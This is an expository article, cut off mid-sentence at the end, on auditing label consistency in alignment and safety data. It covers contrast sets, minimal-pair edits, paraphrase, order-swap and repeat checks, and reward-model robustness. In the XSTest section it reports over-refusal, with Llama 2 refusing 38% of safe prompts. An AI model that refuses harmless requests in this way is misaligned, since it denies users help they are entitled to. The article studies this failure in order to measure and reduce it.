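# Contrast sets, minimal pairs and paraphrase checks for auditing label consistency in alignment data

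## What it means for labels to be consistent

Alignment data are the labelled examples from which a language model learns how it should behave. A person or another model looks at each example and records a judgement, such as which of two answers is better, whether a request is dangerous, or how many points out of five a reply deserves. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the judgements favour. Developers want all of these judgements to follow a single labelling rule, but thousands of people may have made them, on different days and with different readings of the rule. Contrast sets, minimal pairs and paraphrase checks test whether the labels do follow one rule. An auditor changes an example slightly and checks whether the label changes when it should and stays the same when it should.

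### What alignment data look like

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one of them as better. For example, a prompt might ask for an explanation of rainbows for a six-year-old. One response describes sunlight and raindrops, and the other derives the angle of refraction. The labeller marks the first as chosen and the second as rejected. Some data sets also record how strong the preference is. Labellers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 40,476 pairs, gave scores from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

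A safety label sorts a prompt or a response into a category. For example, "How should I get rid of old medicines?" is a safe prompt. WildGuardTrain, the data set *GLiGuard* (2026) relies on, has separate labels for whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe, and whether the response complies or refuses. Other data sets allow a middle category, such as "borderline" in *DT-Guard* (2026), which contains about 5.5% of its final examples.

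A graded rating puts a response on a scale. If a model is asked for the largest planet and replies "Jupiter, which has exactly four moons", a labeller might give it 5 out of 5 for following the instruction and 2 for truthfulness. UltraFeedback, one of the data sets in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), has ratings for both of these aspects, as well as honesty and helpfulness. Safety can also be graded, as in the five risk levels of *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026).

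Labels may come from people, a model or both. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, and had three to five of them judge each pair. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled UltraFeedback and a similar data set, Nectar. Wang and colleagues object that such data can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses. They put its accuracy at 86.0% on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known answers, but they also criticise RewardBench, so the exact figure deserves little weight. For one data set in *GSPR* (2025), GPT-4 assigned the labels and people audited 500 of them, with over 90% agreement on whether the prompt was safe.

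Labels can only be judged consistent against a particular labelling rule, so an auditor has to settle on the rule first. Some rules are more detailed than others. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) gives each safety label a definition, the principles behind it, the behaviour that violates it and the behaviour it permits. Rules also vary between data sets. *DT-Guard* points out that publicly available safety data sets use different categories and criteria. Two of them can therefore give the same request different labels without either containing a mistake.

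### Consistency, correctness and agreement

Labels are consistent if like cases get like labels. They are correct if they match the labelling rule. Labellers agree if they give the same label to the same example. Labels can easily meet one of these conditions but not another.

Consistent labels can all be wrong. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety data set with 12 human labellers, a refusal counts as a safe response even when the request was dangerous. A labeller who thought the response label described the whole conversation would mark every refusal of a dangerous request "unsafe", however the request or refusal was worded. Those labels would all be wrong even though like cases got the same label. The human labellers had voted on whole conversations, so *Aegis2.0* guarded against this error by having a jury of language models decide separately whether the response itself was harmful wherever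 the vote was "unsafe".

Agreement between labellers does not establish either property. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890, which is high. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with a maximum of 1, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But they had first kept only the three closest scores for each pair and discarded pairs where even those three lay more than two points apart. They give this filtering as one reason for the high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control. Even perfect agreement would not show that the labels are consistent, because three labellers could all approve a request and then all refuse it when it was reworded.

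In a less artificial case from the same data set, labellers from one contractor, Scale AI, gave scores that cluster around −2 and 2, while those from another, Translated, gave scores that cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI, perhaps unintentionally, trained its labellers to give stronger verdicts, though easier prompts could also explain the gap. If they are right, one group gave a 2 for the same difference in quality that the other group scored as a 1. Agreement within each group was high, and a kappa computed within either group would not reveal the problem.

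### The two expectations

For example, a rule might require an assistant to help people with their own accounts and refuse to get them into anyone else's. The label records what the assistant should do.

| Example | Request | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot (the original) | How do I reset the password on my email account? | comply |
| Paraphrase | I need a new password for my email. What are the steps? | comply |
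| Edit that matters | How do I reset the password on my flatmate's email account? | refuse |

The paraphrase turns one question into a statement and a shorter question without changing the substance, so its label should stay the same. The last request only replaces "my" with "my flatmate's", yet the right label flips. These examples show both expectations behind the audit. L(x) is the label that a labeller gives to example x, and e(x) is the same example after an edit e.

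1. If the edit changes nothing that matters under the rule, the label must stay: L(e(x)) = L(x).
2. If the edit changes something that matters, the label must change as the rule says: L(e(x)) = g(L(x)), where g is the change that the rule calls for.

With only two possible labels, g swaps "comply" and "refuse". With graded ratings, the rule often fixes only a direction, such as L(e(x)) > L(x) for an edit that makes a request riskier, and auditors have to decide how to treat ties. To check its five risk levels, *SafeAtlas-VL* had three people each compare 500 pairs of examples and pick the riskier one or call them equal. For pairs with different labels, it scored the answers twice, once counting both ties and reversals as errors and once counting only reversals. Most of the remaining ambiguity was between neighbouring levels, which suggests that auditors should require only that a small edit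 to a graded example not move the rating in the wrong direction.

Preference pairs work the same way. When one response gives the steps and the other refuses, the labeller should choose the steps under the pivot and the refusal under the flatmate's request.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) uses one formula that covers both expectations, Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)). If two inputs stand in a certain relation, such as one paraphrasing the other, then the outputs of f must stand in a matching relation, such as being equal. In a label audit, f is the labeller and Rₒ is the expected relation between the two labels.

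Auditors have to use the rule to decide whether an edit should change the label, because their sense of what counts as a big change in English is a poor guide. If the rule allowed help with other people's accounts at the owner's request, adding "she asked me to" should change the label. If the rule required the assistant to refuse every question about passwords, changing the account's owner should leave the label the same, as a paraphrase would.

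### What a conflict proves

A conflict is a pair of examples whose labels break the expected relation. If the relation is right, meaning that the correct labels under the rule satisfy it, then at least one of the two labels is wrong, because two correct labels would not break it. We can conclude this without knowing the correct label for either example.

A conflict between two labels does not show which one is wrong. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged that one sentence neither followed from another nor contradicted it, but after a paraphrase judged that it did follow. One of the answers had to be wrong, and they had to read the text to find out which. The first answer was right, because the text did not establish that the man it described was performing; he could have been playing at home. When only two labels are possible, exactly one label in a conflicting pair is wrong, because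 two wrong labels would still satisfy the expected relation. When three or more are possible, both labels in the pair may be wrong.

Four ways of labelling the password requests show what the checks catch:

| Pivot | Paraphrase | Flatmate's account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | comply | refuse | no conflict; all correct |
| comply | refuse | refuse | paraphrase conflicts with pivot; one label wrong |
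| refuse | refuse | refuse | flatmate's account conflicts with pivot; two labels wrong |
| refuse | refuse | comply | no conflict; all wrong |

A labeller who marks every request that mentions a password for refusal will pass the paraphrase check. Only an edit that changes the correct label exposes the habit. The same is true of a labeller who marks all refusals unsafe. Replacing the refusal with a harmful answer should change the label, but it doesn't. Comparing the pivot with each of the other two requests catches six of the eight possible labellings. The two that pass are the correct labelling and its exact opposite.

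A labeller is unlikely to hold the exact opposite of a sensible rule about passwords. Graded ratings are more vulnerable to consistent errors. A labeller who rates every reply one point too high will get every rating wrong, yet pass every check of whether one reply should score the same as, higher than or lower than another, until the scores reach the top of the scale.

Cho and colleagues measured how often wrong answers pass consistency checks by running about 560,000 tests on three language models, using four tasks with known correct answers. The expected relation held in roughly 80% of the tests, comprising 53% where the answer to the original input was right and 27% where it was wrong. The original answer was therefore wrong in about a third of the tests that passed. They note that a model that gets the original wrong often gets the edited version wrong in a similar way. I would not apply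 that proportion to safety labels, because the study tested models answering questions and classifying text rather than people labelling alignment data, and because one task allowed several correct answers, which probably inflates the error count. But the mechanism still applies, because a labeller who has misread the rule will misread it for both versions.

There are other reasons why passing is weak evidence. A contrast set is a pivot example with a group of small edits, most of which should change the label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) claim only "negative predictive power" for the contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Failing shows that there is a problem, but passing doesn't rule one out, because nobody can write and label every input near the pivot. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) add in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive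 Evaluation* that a system's behaviour on minimal pairs may not predict its general behaviour, particularly when the test sentences differ from the text it handles in use.

Inferring an error from a conflict also assumes that the expected relation is right, which it may not be. Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. For instance, a deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, but the expected answer stayed the same.

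### Where the tests come from

The idea of a minimal pair comes from linguistics. "Bat" and "pat" differ in one sound and are different words, so the difference between b and p matters in English. If swapping two sounds never produces a different word, the difference between them does not matter. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), built a test of machine understanding on the same principle. In their best-known example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and "they" means the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Because so little else changes, word order and vocabulary offer no shortcut to the answer. Good pairs proved hard to write. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", "he" means Bill, but if "jealous" is replaced with "pleased", either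 man could be the winner, so it is unclear whether the answer should change. Gardner and colleagues (2020) cite this work as a forerunner of contrast sets. Also in 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, turned the expectations that some changes should matter and others should not into routine tests for language systems. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as a different place name in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes one that should, such as adding "You are lame", after which the sentiment score must not rise. One commercial system failed the place-name test 20.8% of the time and the "You are lame" test 34.6% of the time.

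Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea for these tests from software engineering, where testers often cannot tell whether an output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) give the example of finding the shortest route through a large network. Checking that a route is the shortest may be impractical, but if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. If the program gives two different distances, it must be faulty, by the reasoning in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024). If the distances match, both may still be wrong, which *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) lists as a major limit of the method. Software testing also has a counterpart to agreement between labellers. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes differential testing, which runs two programs that should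 give the same answer and treats any difference as a possible bug. The main loss in applying these methods to language is exactness. A tester who checks that x² equals (−x)² can flip the sign perfectly every time, as Cho and colleagues observe, but people can disagree about which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated when the instruction is to "replace the keywords with unrelated terms".

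## Small edits that should change the label

Gardner and colleagues leave it to an expert to decide what counts as a small edit, and build a formal definition around that judgement. The local decision boundary around a pivot x is the set of nearby examples with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}

Here y′ is the correct label of x′, d measures the distance between two examples, and ε is the cut-off for "nearby". "Boundary" usually means the line where one label changes to another, but no such line can be drawn between sentences, so the paper uses the labelled points instead. A contrast set is any sample of those points. The paper gives no formula for d. Instead, someone who knows the task writes an example that is similar to the pivot but differs in a way that matters.

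The edit has to be small because gaps in a data set can let a model succeed with a crude rule. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence implies the other, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one implies the other. A model can therefore score well by answering "no" whenever it sees one of those words. A small edit can keep the word but change the right answer, and a model that relies on the rule will then get one of the two versions wrong.

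### Contrast sets for ten data sets

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten data sets, on tasks from judging film reviews to parsing grammar. They recommend listing the phenomena that a data set should cover, drawing pivots from its test set, and editing the pivots according to the list. For DROP, which asks questions about numbers and events in a passage, they added steps of reasoning, inverted the meaning ("shortest" became "longest") or changed the order of events. Five of the ten show how much the work varied:

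| Data set | What the label records | Edited examples | Time per edit | Model's score, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | answer to a question about a passage | 947 | about 1 minute | 79.9 → 54.2 |
| NLVR2 | whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 994 | 30 seconds for text, 2 minutes for a photograph | 76.4 → 61.1 |
| Quoref | who or what a passage refers to | 700 | about 3 minutes | 70.5 → 55.4 |
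| PERSPECTRUM | whether an argument supports a claim | 217 | about 3 minutes | 90.3 → 85.7 |
| UD English | which word a phrase attaches to | 150 | 10–15 minutes | 64.7 → 46.0 |

For most data sets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. The grammar data set took longer because only a small fraction of its sentences allowed a suitable edit. One such edit changed "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders" to "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", which makes the "with" phrase describe the demanding instead of the talks.

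They want the designers of a data set to write the edits, because the designers know which phenomena it should cover and would struggle to explain them to crowd workers. (Crowd workers had already edited the same film reviews for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton in 2020.) They also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing, because the edits would drift towards that model's weaknesses and the set would no longer represent the task. They do allow trying a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena are worth working on.

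All of this work tested trained models on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. Gardner and colleagues treated the labels as correct and counted a model wrong wherever it differed from them. Every model scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers answered examples from four of the data sets themselves, and nobody answered examples they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. They also measured contrast consistency, which is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the pivot. On NLVR2, the model got 61.1% of the edited examples right but only 30.1% of the sets entirely right.

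### Auditing labels with the same edits

In a label audit, the labels are in doubt, so the pivots come from the training data and the edited examples go back to whoever labels that data, not to a model trained on it. The auditor has to work out each expected label from the rule instead of flipping the pivot's recorded label, which may be wrong. For example, if a labeller had marked a request to reset the user's own password as "refuse", flipping that label would make "comply" the expected answer when the request is edited to involve a flatmate's account.

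The audit then runs as follows:

1. Draw pivots at random from the training data.
2. Split the labelling rule into clauses.
3. For each clause that could affect a pivot, write one edit that changes what the clause depends on and nothing else.
4. Record the expected labels of the pivot and the edit, and the clause that decides them, before anyone labels the edit.
5. Put the edit through the normal labelling process, mixed in with ordinary work and away from its pivot.
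6. Compare the labels with the expected relation and count the conflicts for each clause.

*HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for hate-speech detectors, is a good model for the third step. Each of its 29 tests covers one kind of expression. Slurs and swearing have separate tests, so a failure on one is not mistaken for a failure on the other. Eleven tests cover harmless text, and every harmless example is a minimal edit of a hateful one. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants".

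Suppose the rule about passwords has two further clauses. The assistant may help with another person's account if the owner has asked for the help, and it must not help anyone get round a suspension. An audit might produce these results:

| Clause under test | Pivot | Edited request | Expected labels | Recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse access to other people's accounts | How do I reset the password on my email account? | How do I reset the password on my flatmate's email account? | comply, refuse | comply, refuse |
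| Help if the owner has asked for it | How do I reset the password on my flatmate's email account? | How do I reset the password on my flatmate's email account? She asked me to. | refuse, comply | refuse, refuse |
| Refuse to get round a suspension | How do I reset the password on my email account? | How do I get round the suspension on my email account? | comply, refuse | comply, comply |

The permission and suspension edits both produce conflicts, which are the labels we would expect from someone who looked only at whose account it was. The permission edit needs the flatmate's request as its pivot, because permission makes no difference to people's own accounts. In general, testing an exception requires a pivot that the rule would treat the other way without the exception.

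Labellers should not see the pivot and the edit side by side. They never see such pairs in their ordinary work, and the comparison would draw their attention to the one word that differs, so the audit would probably find too few conflicts. But if the two are shown separately, they may go to different people, and some conflicts will then reflect disagreement between labellers. Labelling some unchanged pivots a second time shows how often labels differ for that reason alone.

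The advice about models also applies to labellers. If edit writers can see which edits the labellers get wrong, they will write more of those, and the conflict rate will depend on the writers' ingenuity as much as on the data.

The expected labels also need checking. For PERSPECTRUM, one annotator reworded each claim to mean the opposite and two others labelled the result. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) reports that four out of five annotators agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases in the original *HateCheck*. Disagreement was higher in the multilingual version, which marks the cases where most annotators disagreed with the language experts so that users can filter them out. Auditors can do the same before blaming a labeller for a conflict.

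Counting conflicts clause by clause is more useful than measuring contrast consistency, which falls as the contrast sets grow. A labeller who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, gets every label right in 81% of sets of two examples but only 66% of sets of four. Two equally well-labelled data sets could therefore get quite different scores if their contrast sets differ in size.

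### Where the edit goes

In safety data, the edit is usually made to the request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by minimal edits. For example, "kill a Python process", which means closing a computer program, becomes "kill a person". The safe prompts come in ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. In six types, each safe prompt has its own unsafe counterpart. In the other four, which concern discrimination and privacy, two safe prompts share each unsafe one. If an auditor reused those four types, one wrong label on a shared prompt would produce two conflicts.

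Röttger and colleagues' results show why an audit needs both halves of each pair. With its original system prompt, Meta's chat model Llama 2 fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 38% of the safe ones. A model from Mistral AI fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Either model could look almost perfect if it were tested on just one half of each pair. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, though they could not check because Meta had not published the data. If they are right, every label in that data could have been correct, and only new examples, such as the edits in a contrast set, would show how the labellers treat a harmless use of the word.

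The expected labels in *XSTest* depend on a rule that a developer may not share. Röttger and colleagues think models should refuse the unsafe prompts "for most applications". They also accept that it may be worth refusing some requests set in fiction, such as how to stage a massacre for a TV show, because users could otherwise get dangerous answers by presenting their requests as fiction. An auditor should therefore work out the expected labels from the rule the labellers were given. The prompts are also short, simple questions in English, so they are a poor guide to labels on long conversations.

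In a preference pair, the edit can be made to one of the responses. Two ordinary responses may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, and the label does not show which difference decided it. To address this, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, took a response from the model they wanted to train and had GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, revise it lightly. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one. They measured similarity as the number of tokens (words or parts of words) found in both responses divided by the number found in either. It averaged 43% for the revised pairs, 39% for two separate responses from the same model and 18% for pairs from UltraFeedback.

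At 43%, the revised pairs are still far from minimal, and GPT-4 Turbo was told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. The label is also assumed, because nobody judged whether the revision was better. This may be good enough for training, but an audit needs a narrower edit. The auditor could copy a response with correct steps for resetting a password and change one step to tell the user to post the new password on a public forum. The labeller should prefer the original. To reverse an existing label, the auditor could put the same flaw in the chosen response and leave the rejected one unchanged. The labeller should then prefer the rejected response if its only fault was being curt.

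The edit can also be made to the prompt, leaving both responses unchanged. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced more than 20,000 examples of this kind, written by GPT-4 Turbo. Each context has a counterpart that reverses which response is preferred, so someone who ignored the context and always picked the same response would be right exactly half the time. Favoring long or polite responses wouldn't help, because the responses are the same in both contexts.

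### The same request in two situations

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses this design to test whether assistants that remember a user's preferences know when to set them aside. The two items in each of its 1,227 pairs have the same preference, request and four candidate replies, and differ only in the situation. In one pair, the user wants food to be mouth-numbingly hot and asks, "What should I order?" He is eating alone in one situation and sharing with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce in the other. The reply that recommends extra bird's-eye chillies is suitable only when he is eating alone.

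GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs and another model checked them. A third model then saw the request and the replies, but not the preference or either situation, and chose the best reply in each of three trials. If it chose the preference-following reply more than once, Lu and colleagues discarded the pair because the wording might have revealed the answer. Auditors of preference data could use this check to find responses that win regardless of the prompt.

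They also had two people audit 200 pairs, after revising the situations in 107 of them. The annotators saw the situations in random order with the original labels hidden. Both confirmed the original direction for 180 pairs and found the opposite direction for 16. They did not jointly confirm a contrast for the other four. All 93 unrevised pairs kept their direction, so the 16 reversals were about 15% of the revised pairs. Rewriting a situation seems to have sometimes changed which side the preference suited, while the recorded labels stayed the same. An auditor who polishes the wording of an edit should therefore work out the expected label again.

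The perfect record of the 93 pairs offers only limited reassurance, because they were the pairs nobody had chosen to revise. Lu and colleagues do not extend their figures to the original 1,227 pairs, and they say the reversals "require review, not automatic relabeling".

The replies did worse than the situations. In 157 of the 200 pairs, both annotators accepted the preference-following reply in the situation it was meant to fit, and in 165 both rejected it in the other situation. In 20 of the 400 situations, neither annotator found any reply acceptable. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight models at choosing between the replies, chose suitable replies for both situations in 66.4% of the 1,227 pairs. As a labeller, it would have broken the expected relation in about a third of the pairs, though flawed replies probably caused some of those failures.

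### How edits go wrong

Some edits change two things. "How do I get into my flatmate's email account without her noticing?" changes the account's owner and adds secrecy. A labeller who ignores ownership might still pass a test of it by refusing because of the secrecy. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a collection of Russian sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, had annotators reject a pair if it was implausible, failed to isolate the intended feature or altered several at once. The same instructions would suit a label audit. Preference pairs need particular care because inserting a flaw usually makes a response longer as well as worse.

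Other edits leave the correct label unclear. If the request becomes "How do I reset the password on our email account?", the rule does not settle whether one owner may lock out the other. A conflict here is useful because it reveals a missing clause, but it isn't a labelling error. *Hatemoji* (2021), a test suite for hate expressed with emoji, shows how common such cases can be even in careful work. Three annotators labelled 3,930 cases, and its creators reviewed the 289 on which the annotators disagreed or which one of them had flagged as unrealistic. After interviewing the annotators to separate faulty cases from annotators' mistakes, they replaced 119 cases, or 3% of the total. That many bad edits would seriously distort the result if the true conflict rate were 5%, and auditors can correct for them only if they have estimated how many there are.

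Unnatural text is hard to avoid when writers have to make an existing sentence mean something new. One edit by Gardner and colleagues describes frogs that are "difficult to see when on stormy days in the plants". In the noodle example, one reply suggests that the user "let broth carry the flavor in another lane". If a labeller gets an example like this wrong, the wording may have caused the mistake.

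Vamvas and Sennrich measured how much unfamiliar text can distort the results of such tests. They tested English-to-German translation systems for two errors that the systems hardly ever make, one of which was replacing ordinary nouns with "Ding", the German for "thing". They swapped a noun for "Ding" in human translations and checked whether each system gave the correct version a higher probability. Small systems trained on the output of larger ones did so only 94.7% of the time, which suggested that they sometimes make the error. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations, which resemble the systems' own output, the figure rose to 98.7%. For an error that translation systems do make, dropping the German prefix "un-" and so reversing a word's meaning, it rose from 78.3% to 93.9%. Unfamiliar text had caused most of the apparent failures, but some were real.

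They recommend building pairs from machine-written text to predict what a system will write, but still consider human-written pairs useful for testing how well it handles unusual input. Their advice concerns translation systems, but there is a similar risk with labellers. A person who spends all day labelling long responses from a chat model may have trouble with a terse sentence that an auditor wrote. Auditors should edit real examples from the data and keep the original style, including any typos.

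It would also be sensible to borrow the idea of testing for an implausible fault, by including edits that no competent labeller should get wrong, such as changing a request for a cake recipe into one for a nerve agent. If 4% of those edits produce conflicts, a 5% conflict rate on the permission clause is weak evidence that labellers misunderstand permission.

The last problem is the clause that nobody thought to test. Gardner and colleagues do not expect even experts to find every gap by intuition. A written rule gives auditors a better starting list, but labellers also have to decide cases that its writers never imagined. For example, someone may want to get into the account of a parent who has died, and the owner can no longer ask for help. An auditor who picks tidy examples to suit the clauses will probably never see such a request, but drawing the pivots at random gives some chance of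 finding one.

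## Paraphrases and other edits that should leave the label alone

A labeller can pass every test in a contrast set and still give different labels to two wordings of the same request. Auditors therefore also need edits that should make no difference. There are four checks of this kind:

| Check | What the auditor changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | the wording of the example | the label stays the same |
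| Instruction rewording | the wording of the labelling instructions | the label stays the same |
| Order swap | which of two responses comes first | the choice follows the response |
| Repeat | nothing | the label stays the same |

The order swap is easy to score wrongly. Suppose a labeller prefers the simple explanation of rainbows when it comes first. The labeller should still prefer it after the swap, so the recorded label should change from "first" to "second". An auditor who compares the recorded labels without allowing for this will count every correct answer as a conflict.

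### Why auditors need the repeat check

If a labeller sometimes gives the same unchanged item a different label, some of the conflicts in the other three checks would have happened without any edit, and the repeat check measures how many.

AI labellers vary because they usually pick each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies of language models that compare or rate responses. These AI judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If a judge repeated its verdicts only 70% of the time, a 30% conflict rate between originals and paraphrases would be no evidence that the wording mattered.

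The comparison can be made exact when only two labels are possible. Let p be the chance that the labeller marks the original "comply", and q the chance for the paraphrase. If the labels are independent:

- two labels of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p);
- two labels of the paraphrase differ with probability 2q(1 − q);
- a label of the original and a label of the paraphrase differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

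Suppose a labeller gives one of two labels with probability p to the original and q to the paraphrase. The rate at which the two versions get different labels, minus the average rate at which each version gets different labels when repeated, is (p − q)². This is zero if the rewording doesn't affect the labeller and positive if it does. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the original and paraphrase get different labels 42% of the time. The original gets different labels when repeated 18% of the time, so the rewording seems to add 24 points. But the paraphrase gets different labels when repeated 48% of the time, so the average is 33% and the real excess is only 9 points. Auditors should therefore repeat both versions. The same calculation works for reworded instructions and swapped responses.

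Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times on each of 29 pairs of responses. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. With two possible verdicts and a rate of 14%, two single labels for the same pair would differ from each other 24% of the time. The rate varied widely across pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on at least eight pairs, but differed from its most common verdict more than 20% of the time on eight others.

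These rates are probably higher than an ordinary data set would produce, because Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses between trials, so order may have caused some of the changes. A clean repeat check keeps the order fixed. It also needs fresh answers, so Norman and colleagues turned off caching, the reuse of stored answers. With human labellers, auditors should ask the same person again after enough time for them to forget the first label.

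### Making paraphrases and checking them

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as texts that carry the same meaning but can use different words and structures. Counting shared words is a poor way to find them. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same but have no words in common. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" changes only one word but reverses the meaning. Whether two texts are paraphrases can also depend on context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are usually interchangeable, but they may not be for someone who dislikes chihuahuas and is fond of other dogs.

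In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe AUGMENT, a procedure that produces paraphrases of a chosen type and filters out the bad ones. They built it to test how language models answer questions, but an auditor could use most of it on labelled examples.

1. **Produce.** A language model receives one narrow instruction, such as to replace only the prepositions, and writes up to five versions in order of preference. Chataigner and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1.
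2. **Filter.** Software checks that each version follows the instruction, keeps the meaning and sounds natural. For meaning, it turns both sentences into lists of numbers and requires a similarity score of at least 0.75. For naturalness, it measures how improbable each sentence is to a small language model, and rejects a paraphrase that scores more than 2.5 times as high as the original.
3. **Check.** People judge the paraphrases by the same three criteria. Two annotators judged 4,452 of them, and a third broke ties.

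The results varied greatly between the five types of paraphrase:

| Type | Example | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Accepted by the filter and valid according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | results of the competition → results for the competition | 0.76–0.92 | 89% |
| Synonyms | Google bought YouTube → Google acquired YouTube | 0.16–0.23 | 67% |
| Active or passive voice | Pat loves Chris → Chris is loved by Pat | 0.33–0.51 | 43% |
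| Formal style | I got your email → I have received your email | 0.75–0.79 | 93% |
| African American English | They are walking too fast → They walking too fast | 0.45–0.59 | 83% |

More than half of the changes of voice that passed the filter were invalid. Many of them would still be usable in a label audit, because a paraphrase counted as invalid if it also swapped in a synonym, even a harmless one. When annotators disagreed, it was mostly about whether a sentence sounded natural. Chataigner and colleagues set the filter's thresholds on the same human judgements they used to score it, so the filter may do worse on new text.

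For an audit, the filter should prioritize rejecting bad paraphrases over keeping every good one, because a discarded good paraphrase is easy to replace, while a bad one that gets through may produce a false conflict. The human check is used to estimate how many bad ones get through.

When no version passes, AUGMENT keeps the original sentence. An auditor should drop the example instead, because keeping the original would turn a paraphrase check into a repeat check and make the labels look more stable than they are.

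Chataigner and colleagues warn that a language model may refuse to rephrase hateful text, so the examples that most need checking could be missing from the audit. They also found that the naturalness filter harmed the African American English paraphrases most, and they suspect that the small model was biased against the dialect. None of their annotators had formal expertise in the dialect. An auditor who wants to know whether labellers treat a dialect fairly should ask people who speak it to check the examples.

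### Rewordings that should change the label

A paraphrase can keep the general meaning and still change something that the labelling rule depends on. For example, the instructions for AUGMENT's formal style include an informal message from someone who enjoys watching "my lil guy" act things out. In the formal version, "my lil guy" becomes "my companion", and acting things out becomes role-playing. "My lil guy" suggests a small child or a pet, but "my companion" could easily be an adult. Under a rule that protects children, the two messages might need different labels.

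Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, show how an auditor could detect such changes. They had a language model record facts about each request, such as its topic, whether it concerned fiction, history or study, and whether it asked for a method or a set of steps. The model recorded similar facts about the response, and eight written rules then turned all these facts into a verdict. Under these rules, refusing a request on a sensitive topic is justified if it asks for a method, even in fiction, but unjustified if it has a fictional setting and asks for no method.

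A novelist might ask, "Why do burglars in my story prefer skeleton keys?" A careless paraphrase might be "How would burglars in my story make skeleton keys?" A similarity filter could well accept it, because the topic, setting and most of the words are the same. But under Lyu and Rahmani's rules, the paraphrase changes the correct verdict on a refusal from unjustified to justified. A labeller who follows the rules would therefore give the two versions different labels, when the auditor expects them to match.

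Tone is harder to handle because it sometimes reveals intent. "How do I reset the password on this email account?" could come from the account's owner. Adding "before she notices" expresses urgency, but it also shows that the account almost certainly belongs to someone else. A politer or angrier version of the original question gives no such evidence, so its label should normally stay the same. Lyu and Rahmani similarly count a request as educational only if it mentions learning, teaching, study or research, so a generally informational tone is not enough.

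Besides filtering paraphrases for general meaning, the auditor can list the facts the rule depends on and check that each paraphrase preserves them. If the rule depends on intent, reviewers should also say what they think the user wants in each version, without seeing the other version. A paraphrase that changes their answer belongs in a contrast set.

### When the labeller is a reward model

A reward model scores responses, usually after training on preference pairs, and its scores can take the place of human labels. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt, then trained a language model on the chosen responses. If the reward model's choices depend on irrelevant wording, so does the training data.

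To test for this, they took pairs with known answers from RewardBench and applied 28 kinds of edit. Some added ten quotation marks to each end of the text or put spaces around punctuation. Others imitated everyday noise with typos, machine paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. A third group targeted computer code, mathematics and safety. The scores could change, because quotation marks might make both responses slightly worse, but their order had to stay the same:

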